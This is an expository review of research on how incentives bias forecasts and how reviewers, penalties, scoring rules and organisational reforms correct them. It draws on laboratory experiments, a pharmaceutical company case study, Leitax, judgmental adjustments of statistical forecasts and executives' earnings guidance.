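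*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, works out how far payments can offset a forecaster's stake in the decision that the forecast informs. In the main example, a city asks experts for the probability of an extreme storm and uses their answers to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction firms and want more spending, while others own property that the barriers would devalue.

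The usual way to pay for an honest probability is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. The best-known one penalises the square of the error. Suppose the city offers an expert a fee and deducts a share of it equal to the squared error. An expert who says 30% keeps 51% of the fee if the storm comes and 91% if it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance is 30% expects to keep 79% of the fee by saying so, but only 75% by saying 50%.

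Now suppose the city will spend £10 million multiplied by the reported probability, and the expert will receive 1% of that spending. Each percentage point added to the report then earns the expert another £1,000. If the expert believes the probability is 30%, the city should spend £3 million.

| Maximum fee | Expert's best report | Overspending |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 80% | £5 million |
| £1 million | 35% | £500,000 |
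| £5 million | 31% | £100,000 |

The expert's stake is £100,000, the difference in what they stand to gain between reporting 0% and reporting 100%. The maximum fee must be ten times that stake (£1 million) to limit the bias to five percentage points, and fifty times (£5 million) to limit it to one point. No fee removes the bias completely, because the gain from exaggerating grows in proportion to the exaggeration while the penalty grows with its square, so the gain from a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the penalty.

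Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this holds for any payment rule and any way of turning reports into a decision, provided the decision responds to the reports at all. When the city bases its spending on the average of $n$ reports, there are always some beliefs the experts could hold for which manipulation shifts the spending by at least roughly

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the total of the experts' stakes per pound spent, $\beta$ is the city's budget for paying them, and $\ell$ is how much spending changes as the average report goes from 0% to 100%. The city can reduce the distortion by paying more, consulting more experts, or making its spending less responsive to their reports. But a less responsive decision makes less use of good information, and splitting a fixed budget among more experts gives each of them less reason to do the research. Wüthrich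 and colleagues designed a payment rule that comes close to this limit for some types of decision by concentrating the rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. They tested it in a simulation based on data about loans in Uganda.

Bribes are easier to prevent than stakes the experts already have. If a construction company promises an expert a share of all spending on barriers, it must pay that share even on the £3 million the city would have spent anyway, so a small bribe is expensive for how little it changes. If the city's payment budget is large enough compared with what the company would gain, the company does best to offer nothing, and the experts report honestly. An organisation may therefore get more from cutting a forecaster's existing ties than from paying the forecaster enough to outweigh them.

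A bonus for accuracy can also give forecasters a reason to misreport if only the best forecaster wins it. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a figure above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

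### When the forecast or the forecaster changes the outcome

An organisation can pay for accuracy only if it eventually sees the outcome, and the forecast itself may prevent that. Wüthrich and colleagues mention a company that asks for sales forecasts to decide whether to build a new electric car. If the forecasts are low and the company drops the car, nobody learns how it would have sold. A forecaster who wants the project stopped can therefore predict low sales and, if the company drops the car, face no penalty for error.

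Forecasters may also be able to make their predictions come true in harmful ways. The same paper describes an employee who predicts that a software release will be late and then has a reason to delay it. It cites Shi and colleagues (2009), who found that a company with $n$ forecasters may have to pay up to $n$ times as much to remove such temptations as it would if the forecasters had no influence over the event. The Soviet formula avoids this danger because producing more always pays more. Its drawback, as in the example of the extra customers, is that the forecast becomes a commitment the forecaster works to meet.

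### Rewards that arrive late

A forecaster with no stake in an event and no influence over it may still bias a forecast if the reward is years away. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study events without a scheduled date, such as wars, volcanic eruptions and technological breakthroughs. Organisers often score these forecasts as soon as the event happens, or at a final deadline if it does not. People generally value money more if they get it sooner, so they give more weight to being right in cases where the event comes early.

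Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an event will happen almost at once and a 20% chance that it will happen only at the end of five years. The honest probability that it happens at all is 40%. If a reward now is worth half as much again to the forecaster as the same reward in five years, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 8% a year, the report that maximises the expected value of a squared-error score is

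$$\frac{0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.20 \times 0.5} \approx 0.45$$

The direction of the distortion depends on the question. If an outcome could be ruled out early but confirmed only at the end, the same forecaster would report too low a probability. For questions about when an event will happen, Hoga and Lehmann prove that the distortion under a standard score is always towards earlier dates. If an event is certain to occur within ten years and equally likely at any moment, a forecaster with a discount rate of 5% a year does best to report a 56% chance that it occurs in the first five years, when the honest figure is 50%.

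Hoga and Lehmann also examined tournament forecasts from the forecasting platform Metaculus and found strong evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts of events that can happen at any time probably overstate the chance that they happen early. They discuss four possible remedies but still consider honest reporting inherently hard to reward for such events. Paying everyone on the same distant date would remove the reason to favour early outcomes, but a bonus due in ten years gives forecasters little reason to work on the forecast today.

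## Laboratory experiments on biased forecasts and their correction

In a company, others can't be sure what a forecaster expected, so it is hard to measure how biased a forecast was or how much of the bias a reviewer removed. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the information, shows it only to the forecaster, and sets the incentives for both the forecaster and the reviewer. Researchers can then measure separately whether review removes the average bias and whether the final number still rises and falls with the true value.

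### Right on average, wrong in each case

Scheele ran her main experiment with 64 students at the University of Cologne and published a shorter version of the work with Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker in *Management Science*. Half the students played a sales department that forecast demand. The other half were the reviewers, playing an operations department that received the forecast and ordered stock. Expected demand changed each round, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 30, and only the forecaster saw it. Actual demand was expected demand plus random variation, which also had a standard deviation of 30. Both players knew these distributions and how the other was paid. They played anonymously and changed partners every round.

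Reviewers lost 10 points for every unit they ordered above or below actual demand, and 1,000 points were worth €1. Their best order was therefore the expected demand. In the first version of the game, forecasters earned 16 points for every unit sold and lost nothing for a bad forecast, so they always wanted more stock.

Forecasters inflated expected demand by 40.7 units on average, and reviewers cut the forecasts by 38.9, so the average order was within two units of the right answer. But individual orders were only weakly related to expected demand. The correlation was 0.30, which means that differences in expected demand accounted for about 9% of the variation in orders.

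To see how both results can hold, suppose two forecasters each expect to sell 100 units. One reports 100 and the other 180. Their average exaggeration is 40, so a reviewer who cannot tell them apart takes 40 off each forecast and orders 60 and 140. The average order is right, but each order is off by 40 units. In the experiment, exaggeration had a standard deviation of 41.6 units, so reviewers faced the problem of unknown bias described in the earlier theory sections.

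Some arithmetic on Scheele's figures shows how much of the damage the reviewers did themselves. A reviewer who ignored every forecast and always ordered 100 would have missed expected demand with a standard deviation of 30 units. The forecasts correlated with expected demand at 0.56, so a reviewer who made the best use of them would have reduced this to

$$30\sqrt{1-0.56^2} \approx 25$$

The actual figure was 36.5. Reviewers had useful information and still did worse than if they had thrown it away.

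On average, the reviewers responded sensibly to the forecasts, raising their orders by about 0.28 units for each extra unit in the forecast. Anyone who had applied that weight consistently, from the right starting point, would have come close to 25. But corrections to similar forecasts varied widely between reviewers and between rounds, and this inconsistency added more error than the forecasts removed.

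The forecasts were more informative than the standard model of selfish forecasters predicts. Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011), in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, had already found unexpectedly honest forecasts in experiments where a manufacturer forecasts demand and a supplier decides how much capacity to build. According to Scheele, trust in those experiments depended on conditions such as the cost of capacity and the uncertainty of demand. Özer, Zheng and Chen described a trusting reviewer as one who averages the forecast with what was known beforehand. That description fitted Scheele's data less well than a model in which reviewers work out the bias from the forecaster's pay.

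### Penalties for error

The same students also played versions in which forecasters lost points for every unit of forecast error in either direction.

| Bonus per unit sold | Penalty per unit of error | Average inflation | Reviewers' average change | Correlation of orders with expected demand | Reviewers' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 40.7 | −38.9 | 0.30 | 374 |
| 14 | 3 | 13.3 | −15.4 | 0.68 | 308 |
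| 12 | 7 | 6.9 | −3.9 | 0.82 | 280 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9 | +1.0 | 0.89 | 267 |

The average order was within five units of expected demand in all four versions, and slightly closer with no penalty than with the strongest one. An auditor who checked only whether orders were too high or too low on average would have had no reason to prefer the strongest penalty to none, although orders were far more useful with it.

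Even a perfectly informed reviewer would have lost about 239 points a round to random variation in demand, while one who ignored the forecasts and always ordered 100 would have lost about 339. The difference, about 100 points, is the loss that better information could prevent. Reviewers avoided roughly 70% of it with the strongest penalty, but with no penalty they lost more than they would have by ignoring the forecasts. These benchmarks are approximate for the rounds played because they are calculated from the distributions the players were told about.

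The improvement can't all be credited to the penalty, because the sales bonus fell from 16 to 10 points as the penalty rose, which also gave forecasters less reason to exaggerate. The experiment shows that their whole pay package mattered a great deal, but it does not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the penalty.

### A penalty designed to produce honesty

Equal penalties leave some upward bias, because forecasters still gain from extra stock. Scheele calculated how unequal the penalties would have to be to remove that bias. Let $b$ be the bonus per unit sold, $p_o$ the penalty for each unit by which the forecast is too high, and $p_u$ the penalty for each unit by which it is too low. Suppose a reviewer believes the forecast and orders enough stock to meet demand with probability $\alpha$.

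If the forecaster adds one unit to an honest forecast, the reviewer orders one more unit. That unit sells with probability $1-\alpha$, so the forecaster gains $b(1-\alpha)$ on average. Demand is equally likely to fall above or below an honest forecast, so the extra unit also costs $p_o$ half the time and saves $p_u$ the other half. Honesty is the best choice when the gain and the cost are equal:

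$$b(1-\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_o - p_u)$$

In the experiment, $\alpha$ was one half and $b$ was 10, so the penalty for forecasting too high had to exceed the penalty for forecasting too low by 10 points. Scheele tested two such schemes on the second half of her students, with penalties of 10 and 0 in the first and 12 and 2 in the second. Forecasters went too low, by an average of 16.7 units in the first scheme and 14.8 in the second, instead of reporting honestly. Reviewers noticed and added back about 12 units in each.

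The formula assumes that losing a point matters as much as gaining one. Before the experiment, Scheele had asked 48 other students to compare two salesmen who each took home an extra €100. One received it as a bonus, and the other received a €150 bonus less a €50 penalty for forecast error. Forty of the 48 thought the first man would be happier. In the model she fitted to the experimental results, a point of penalty weighed on forecasters about 3.6 times as much as a point of bonus. They also behaved as if they lost a further 1.8 points for each unit of distortion, which she interpreted as a dislike of lying. The 3.6 probably combines several motives. For example, forecasters could calculate their risk of a penalty, but their bonus depended on what a stranger would order.

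If $\gamma$ is the extra weight on penalties and $\beta$ the dislike of lying, the condition for honesty becomes a range:

$$\frac{2\left(b(1-\alpha)-\beta\right)}{\gamma} \le p_o - p_u \le \frac{2\left(b(1-\alpha)+\beta\right)}{\gamma}$$

By her estimates, the gap between the penalties should be between about 1.8 and 3.8 points, far less than 10. Scheele then tested a gap of 2 on 32 new students. With penalties of 12 and 10, the average forecast was 0.2 units too low, and with penalties of 7 and 5 it was 3.6 too high. The selfish model had predicted that these forecasts would be 14.2 and 29.0 too high. This is stronger evidence than the original fit, because she had not used these students or penalties to make her estimates. But a company would have to run a similar study of its own staff to find the right gap, and repeat it if their attitudes or pay changed.

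Removing the remaining average bias brought little benefit. With equal penalties of 10, forecasts were 3.9 units too high on average and reviewers lost 267 points a round. Penalties of 12 and 10 removed this bias, but reviewers lost 273 points a round, which was not a statistically significant difference. Another scheme from the main experiment, with penalties of 6 and 4, had an average bias of only 1.2 units, but its orders correlated less closely with expected demand than those under equal penalties (0.79 against 0.89).

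Scheele suggests that the size of the penalties matters as well as the gap between them, because large penalties make people behave more alike. For a forecaster whose dislike of lying and extra dislike of penalties are both half the average, her model predicts an exaggeration of 8.2 units with penalties of 7 and 5, but only 4.4 with penalties of 12 and 10. Smaller differences between forecasters help a reviewer who cannot identify this person.

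### When a rule makes the correction

In a further experiment, Scheele replaced the reviewers with a computer that subtracted a fixed amount from every forecast. For each scheme, she set this amount to the exaggeration that the selfish model predicts. The 16 forecasters knew the amount, and a table on their screens showed that their best response was to exaggerate by exactly that amount.

| Penalties for too high / too low | Average inflation, human reviewer | Computer's cut | Average inflation, computer | Average loss, human reviewer | Average loss, computer |
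|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 | 1.2 | 38 | 29.8 | 285 | 283 |
| 8 / 2 | −8.4 | 16 | 10.5 | 288 | 264 |
| 10 / 0 | −16.7 | 0 | −3.5 | 298 | 259 |
| 12 / 2 | −14.8 | 0 | −2.4 | 284 | 254 |

Under the first scheme, forecasts went from almost honest to nearly 30 units too high once everyone knew that the computer would subtract 38. The resulting orders were still about as good as the human reviewers', and under the other schemes they were better. This agrees with the theoretical result that the amount of exaggeration is a poor measure of how well review works.

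The cut of 38 still left the average order about 8 units too low, because some forecasters did not exaggerate enough to offset it. Exaggeration also varied more under that scheme than under the other three. The computer's designer knew the forecasters' pay exactly and could calculate the cut from it, an advantage few real reviewers have.

Forecasters behaved more selfishly with the computer for at least two reasons: they were no longer deceiving a person, and they no longer had to guess how the other side would respond. Scheele's estimates of forecasters' dislike of lying and of the extra weight they put on penalties both fell sharply, and the typical forecaster's dislike of lying was close to zero. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

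A superior's power to reject requests may also weaken honesty. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The Effect of Honesty and Superior Authority on Budget Proposals*, studied subordinates who knew a project's cost and could keep any money they received above it. When the subordinate's request was final, people padded it less if they had to state the cost as a fact than if they merely proposed how to divide the money. When a superior could reject the request, having to state the cost as a fact made no significant difference. One interpretation is that people see a request as an opening bid, rather than a matter of honesty, when somebody can refuse it. The power to reject may still restrain greedy requests, so the result doesn't show that organisations should abolish it. But it suggests that they can't assume people will stay as honest once a reviewer has a veto.

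### When the reviewer knows about the conflict of interest

In the theoretical models, a reviewer who learns the forecaster's motive makes better estimates, even though the forecaster then exaggerates more. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that forecasters did exaggerate more, but reviewers' estimates did not improve.

Researchers asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely. All estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

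Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher figures, and higher still when they knew the estimators had been told about the conflict. Estimators who knew about it discounted the advice, but by less than the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. Advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

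The estimators knew the direction of the bias but had no good way to judge its size. Scheele's reviewers had more information, because they knew the forecaster's exact pay and saw actual demand after each round. Even so, when forecasters faced no penalty, the reviewers removed the average bias but recovered little of the forecasters' information. A note that a forecaster has a conflict of interest is considerably less informative to a reviewer than either the forecaster's exact pay or actual demand.

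### Working with the same partner

Because colleagues usually deal with each other more than once, Scheele ran two more sessions in which 52 new students kept the same partner for 30 rounds. They knew only that the game would last between 20 and 40 rounds, so nobody could plan to cheat in the last one.

Under a scheme with a bonus of 14 and equal penalties of 3, forecasters who kept the same partner exaggerated by 8.0 units on average, compared with 13.3 among students who had changed partners every round. Reviewers cut the forecasts by 6.8 units instead of 15.4, and their average loss fell from 308 to 285 points. The change in the reviewers' behaviour was statistically significant, but the change in the forecasters' was not. Reviewers also ordered more as the rounds went on, while exaggeration showed no clear trend. Keeping the same partner seems to have made reviewers more trusting, but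 the evidence that it made forecasters more honest is weaker.

In the other session, which used the penalties of 6 and 4, forecasts were already close to honest between strangers. They stayed that way between regular partners, with an average error of half a unit. Reviewers' losses did not improve (291 points against 285).

Scheele reports that Özer and his colleagues also found more honest forecasts in repeated dealings, although some distortion remained when the receiver couldn't verify afterwards how far the forecaster had exaggerated. In their study, exaggeration grew and orders fell as the game continued, whereas in Scheele's main experiment forecasts were about 4.9 units lower by the end of a session and orders 3.6 units higher. She thinks penalties may have helped to sustain cooperation, but her students also moved between several pay schemes, while Özer's stayed with one.

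Earlier experience seemed to influence reviewers even when they had a new partner. In the first session of the main experiment, half the students began with the strongest penalties and half with none. Averaged over the session, reviewers who first received fairly honest forecasts ordered about 10 units more than those who first received inflated ones. This difference was only marginally significant, but if it is real, a forecaster may get smaller orders because someone the reviewer dealt with before exaggerated.

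### Departments and committees

Organisations often combine forecasts from several departments instead of asking one person to correct another. Pennings, van Dalen and Rook, who found in an experiment that departmental roles biased forecasts even without pay attached, also tested ways of combining the forecasts. In *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, they report that giving more weight to accurate forecasters halved the biases. Explicitly correcting biased forecasts before combining them reduced intentional and unintentional biases by 35%. The two reductions may have different baselines, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

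Weighting forecasts by accuracy can't remove an upward bias that both departments share. If sales forecasts 120, operations forecasts 90 and the truth is 100, giving operations three-quarters of the weight produces 97.5. But if both forecasts are above 100, any weighted average of them will be too. Correcting each forecast for the department's usual bias can solve this, but it gives every department a reason to anticipate the correction.

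Departments can also discuss their differences. In *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011) put 72 business students in groups of three, each with a marketing director, a production director and a forecasting executive. Each group received an initial statistical forecast, which the researchers had left unchanged, raised by 15% or lowered by 15%. The members first made individual forecasts and then agreed on a group forecast. The students received course credit but no money, so any bias came from the roles.

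The roles shifted the individual forecasts in different directions, as intended. When the initial forecast was undistorted, both the average of the individual forecasts and the group's agreed forecast improved on it. When it was distorted, the groups improved on it to varying degrees. But both methods strongly favoured optimistic forecasts, and including a production director, whose role favoured low forecasts, did not cancel the upward bias. Önkal and colleagues still think discussion may expose and settle conflicting motives efficiently. In a company, that would also depend on whether marketing and production had equal influence over the result.

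### What the laboratory leaves out

The sums in these experiments were small. Scheele's students earned an average of €21.23 for about two hours. She estimated that their dislike of lying was worth 1.8 points per unit, or less than a fifth of a cent. If it stays that small when the stakes grow, it will hardly restrain a manager with a £10,000 bonus at risk. But people may feel worse about a lie that costs a colleague thousands. An experiment at one level of pay can't show whether the dislike of lying grows with the stakes.

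The students also couldn't lose a promotion over a low forecast, and they wouldn't have to work for years beside someone they had accused of exaggerating. Such pressures could make people more honest, by giving them a reputation to protect, or less honest, if a superior wanted a particular number. Laboratory games also involve little politics, since a promoter can't bring in allies and a reviewer can cut the forecast without risking the cancellation of a project that powerful people support. Scheele also followed a pay experiment at a drug company, where some of these pressures were present.

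Laboratory reviewers saw actual demand within minutes, at the end of each round, and could adjust in the next, whereas someone who reviews a railway forecast may wait ten years for the outcome. Laboratory forecasters also knew the exact expected demand, so they could hardly persuade themselves that a convenient forecast was true. When a project's outcome is uncertain, sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration can reinforce each other.

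The reviewers in these games gained nothing by approving an inflated forecast. Scheele set their pay so that the best order for them was also the best for the company, and the estimators in the coin experiment earned more for being accurate. Both groups still had trouble working out what the forecaster knew. A manager whose own bonus or budget depends on the same forecast has the same difficulty and less reason to correct the bias.

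## Sales forecasts and bonus targets inside companies

The pharmaceutical company Scheele studied, which she calls PharmaCo, is one of the twenty largest in its industry. In 2009 and 2010 she interviewed its staff in six countries and analysed its forecasts and sales.

### A review that could not change the number

PharmaCo's product managers marketed its medicines in each country and forecast monthly sales three months ahead. Once a month they presented their forecasts to demand managers, who passed each country's requirements on to the factories. The demand managers' job was to challenge the assumptions behind the forecasts, but the product manager decided if the two disagreed.

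In the country Scheele studied most closely, 38% of a product manager's bonus depended on revenue and market share, and no part of the bonus depended on the forecast. Demand managers, by contrast, earned part of their bonus for keeping stocks and production plans under control. They told Scheele that product managers padded forecasts to be sure of supply, because running out of stock was the only consequence of a bad forecast that product managers felt.

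Across the company, 58% of forecasts were higher than actual sales, which is modest evidence of bias. An honest forecaster who reports the average rather than the median will be too high more than half the time if a few exceptional months pull the average up. The figure also doesn't show how large the errors were. Pay can't explain all of the error, because bonuses were similar from country to country, yet the five best sales units reached 74% to 86% accuracy on prescription medicines, against a company average of 67%.

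A head of supply management called the forecast "a holy thing" that his side could not change. When his side mistrusted the forecast after the review meeting, they and the demand managers adjusted the orders and stocks instead. One demand manager claimed that her department's own forecasts had been more accurate for months. But she saw a problem with taking over the forecasting, because product managers would then blame every shortage on her department.

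Accounting researchers had studied this kind of behaviour as early as 1968, when E. A. Lowe and R. W. Shaw published evidence that managers biased one company's budgets. Lowe and Shahin (1980), in *Internal Audit of the Budgeting Function and the Propensity for Information Bias*, modelled internal auditing as a source of "counterbias", or bias in the opposite direction. At PharmaCo the counterbias appeared in the orders but not in the forecasts, so anyone who studied only the forecasts would have concluded that the reviewers did nothing.

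### Adding accuracy to the bonus

In July 2009 PharmaCo announced a pilot in one large European country. A project team spent six months writing a policy that explained why forecasts mattered and how the company would measure them, and the new bonus, which depended partly on forecast accuracy, took effect in January 2010. Under the policy, the heads of product management could choose how much weight to give accuracy. They chose 6% of a product manager's bonus and 4% of a team leader's, and left the heads' own bonuses unchanged. Since the bonus was 12% of a product manager's pay, accuracy determined about 0.7% of total pay, or roughly €430 a year for someone earning €60,000.

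The company defined accuracy as 100% minus the percentage error, with a minimum of zero, so a forecast of 120 against sales of 100 scored 80%. Scheele compared the year before the announcement with the six months of planning and the first year of the new bonus.

| | Year before | Planning | First year of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription medicines: accuracy | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Prescription medicines: forecasts too high | 58.0% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
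| Consumer products: accuracy | 55.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Consumer products: forecasts too high | 68.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |

Forecasts of consumer products clearly improved. Forecasts of prescription medicines improved less, perhaps because wholesalers stopped buying in 2010 until a government cut in reference prices took effect, which moved sales from one month to another. Scheele found a gain in accuracy of 3.9 percentage points for prescription medicines when leaving out the two affected months and allowing for differences between products.

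Judging by the laboratory games, a penalty this small beside a large revenue bonus should have had very little effect. The timing of the improvement suggests that money was not the main cause. In prescription medicines, the share of forecasts that were too high had dropped below half before anyone's pay changed, and it rose slightly afterwards. In consumer products, more than half of the fall came during the planning months. Scheele warns that the figures for those six months may reflect seasonal effects. If they don't, much of the improvement came from the announcement and the discussions around it, or from managers preparing for a measure they knew was coming. A head of product management thought the crucial change was that his staff now had to discuss the results with their boss, and "nobody likes to present an objective that he did not meet".

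Scheele compares the pilot country with its own past, not with countries that kept the old bonus. PharmaCo was becoming more cost-conscious at the time because health reforms were putting pressure on its prices, so forecasts might have improved even under the old bonus.

The accuracy measure also gave managers a small reason to forecast low. It divides each error by actual sales, so an error of 20 units lowers the score more when sales are 80 than when they are 120. If sales vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the forecast with the highest average score is about 96, which will be too high only about 42% of the time. Few managers would have worked this out with €430 at stake. Still, a fall in the number of high forecasts does not prove that people have started reporting what they believe.

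More accurate forecasts may not have made the company better off. One product manager in South America told Scheele that he would run a big sales campaign even if it hurt his forecast accuracy. That was probably good for the company, and a heavier penalty for inaccurate forecasts might have stopped him. Scheele's measures of accuracy and bias also could not show sales lost to a low forecast, such as when a warehouse was understocked.

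### Giving the process to a group with no stake

PharmaCo left the forecast with people who had a stake in it and changed their pay. Leitax, a consumer electronics company, put a new independent group in charge of the forecasting process. Oliva and Watson studied the change at Leitax in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (2009), and INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* summarises the steps and results.

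Leitax's sales, operations and finance departments had each made their own forecasts. They exchanged spreadsheets without explaining what the variables meant, and passed on other information in hallways and the break room. Oliva and Watson attribute the intentional biases in these forecasts to conflicting incentives and the distribution of power in the company, and the unintentional ones to gaps in each department's knowledge and procedures. A bonus for accuracy might reduce the intentional biases, but it doesn't give finance the information that sales gets from customers.

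In the new process, each department gave the group its information in a standard format, and the group merged everything into a shared file. The departments then made separate forecasts from that file. The group averaged these forecasts, giving more weight to departments whose past forecasts had been more accurate.

Oliva and Watson emphasise that the group managed this process rather than producing a rival forecast. They found that such a group could reduce political conflict enough for the company to keep improving the process. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the group should work separately from other departments and be rewarded only for accuracy.

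Forecast accuracy at Leitax rose from 58% to 85%. Inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million, and inventory turns, the number of times a year that a company sells and replaces its stock, rose from 12 to 26. Multiplying inventory by turns gives a rough estimate of the goods that passed through inventory each year, about $660 million before the change and about $600 million after it. The business may have shrunk slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the fall in inventory.

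It is much harder to say how much of this improvement came from the group's independence. Leitax also standardised its information, had every department forecast from the same file and introduced the weighted average. Agreeing on what the variables meant might have produced a large gain even if the sales department had run the meetings. Companies tend to reform their forecasting after a bad period, when some recovery is likely anyway. Leitax is also a single company, and researchers may have written about it partly because its reform worked.

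The process also created new ways to cheat. A department could put false information into the common file to mislead the other two and so increase its own weight in the average. The group therefore had to verify the data. INSEAD Knowledge describes such a team as an expensive middleman that can slow everything down. Oliva and Watson conclude that a system designed to manage existing biases will generate new ones.

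### When managers adjust a statistical forecast

In many companies, the first forecast comes from software, which isn't subject to bonus incentives. Managers then review the forecast and change it if they think they can improve it. The companies keep a record of both versions, so researchers can see what the managers changed.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives more detail. At the three manufacturers, staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production met each month to agree on final forecasts. They changed 61% to 92% of the statistical forecasts, depending on the company.

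The changes reduced the mean percentage error of the adjusted forecasts by 3.6 points, but upward and downward changes had very different results.

| Manufacturers' forecasts | Raised by managers | Lowered by managers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical statistical forecast | 10% below sales | 14% above sales |
| Typical final forecast | 9% above sales | 2% below sales |
| Mean error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
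| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Changed in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

Managers who lowered a forecast usually had good reason and changed it by about the right amount. In about a third of the increases, the statistical forecast was too low but managers raised it too far, and another third should have been decreases. The median error still fell slightly, so the typical increase did no harm, but some increases made the forecast so much worse that the mean error rose.

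Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast. If a company forecasts 150 and sells 50, the error is 200%. If it forecasts 50 and sells 150, the error is 67%. Excessive increases can therefore add much more to the mean than excessive cuts. The medians are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the cuts still reduced the error about twice as much as the increases did.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that banning upward changes but keeping downward ones would have improved the mean error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. The two figures don't seem to cover the same forecasts. In the 2006 version, 3.6 points is the average gain over all adjusted forecasts, while 20 is the gain over only those that managers lowered. Over all adjusted forecasts, the ban would have gained about 9 points. That is still a big improvement from a rule that requires no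 knowledge of any product. However, the software's forecasts don't account for upcoming promotions, and Fildes and Goodwin accept that most companies couldn't realistically ban every increase.

The researchers blame the bad increases on optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They checked for signs that managers had merely expected promotions to take effect too early, and found none. The forecasters said they were aiming for accuracy. But sales and marketing staff took part in the meetings, and the study didn't compare forecasters with different stakes, so it can't show how much of the bias was sincere.

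Other companies may have the opposite bias. Fildes and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British one in which preferences were evenly divided. Statistical tests also rejected the hypothesis that the bias was the same across the four companies they studied. A correction estimated at one company is therefore a poor guide to the correction needed at another.

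The size of a change was a better clue to its quality. At the manufacturers, the smaller increases were in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Forecasters seemed to make small changes partly to show that they were doing their job. A reviewer could reject most of these small changes without losing much accuracy.

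Upward changes to the retailer's forecasts raised the mean error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, rather than the most likely sales. This is the same confusion as recording 113 units as the forecast when the manager expects to sell 100. A reviewer who had cut these figures to remove the supposed optimism would have left shelves empty. The retailer still had a problem, because nobody had worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for.

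Reviewers could avoid such mistakes if forecasters wrote down why they changed a number. *Against Your Better Judgment* reports a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, in which 69% said their companies recorded the reasons. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. The paper recommends that companies make managers justify changes in writing and then check whether the changes helped.

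More recent evidence appears to agree. *Demand sensing won't fix a forecast nobody trusts*, by the supply-chain vendor Zuloma, reports that a 2024 study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* found that managers' changes improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products, and that upward changes were more likely to reduce it. Zuloma has an interest in the subject, so its summary deserves some caution.

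### Boards that rely on outside forecasts

Chief executives also have bonus targets, and their reviewer is a committee of the company's board. In large American companies, the committee usually sets the target at the start of the financial year. A common measure is earnings per share, the company's profit divided by the number of its shares. The annual bonus is about a fifth of a chief executive's pay, but the target also affects job security. *Pessimistic Earnings Guidance before Annual Incentive Plan Approval*, by Hojun Seo and co-authors, cites research by Bennett and colleagues (2017) in which missing a target more than doubled the probability that the board would force the chief executive out.

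A board that doubts its executives' forecasts can turn to stock analysts, who publish earnings forecasts and don't work for the company. Boards have had more reason to do so since December 2006, when American regulators began requiring companies to disclose bonus targets in detail. Shareholders can now question an easy target, and a board can defend it by citing analysts' forecasts. Seo and co-authors examined 1,173 annual bonus plans from 2006 to 2015 and found that targets followed analysts' forecasts, even after allowing for the previous year's target.

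A compensation committee that bases executives' bonus targets on analysts' forecasts is still exposed to the executives' influence, because analysts get much of their information from them. Companies publish forecasts of their own profits, called earnings guidance, and analysts revise their figures in response. An executive who wants an easier target can publish low guidance shortly before the committee meets. The analysts then lower their forecasts, and the committee, relying on what looks like an independent estimate, lowers the target.

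Seo and co-authors studied 11,866 pieces of annual guidance. Guidance issued in the 90 days before a committee approved the bonus plan was more pessimistic, relative to analysts' forecasts at the time, than guidance issued at other times. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pessimistic guidance was also associated with higher bonuses. Analysts' revised forecasts and the bonus targets that followed statistically accounted for all of this association.

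Executives may be more cautious early in the year because they know less then, and honest caution would also lower targets and raise bonuses. The best evidence against this explanation is that the pessimism appeared when bonuses depended on earnings per share but not when they depended on revenue. It was also greater when the potential bonus was larger and when the company had missed its previous target. But companies choose how to pay their executives, and those that reward revenue may differ in other ways. Seo and co-authors found no such pessimism before the 2006 disclosure rules, but that test is weaker because they had to guess when boards had approved the earlier plans.

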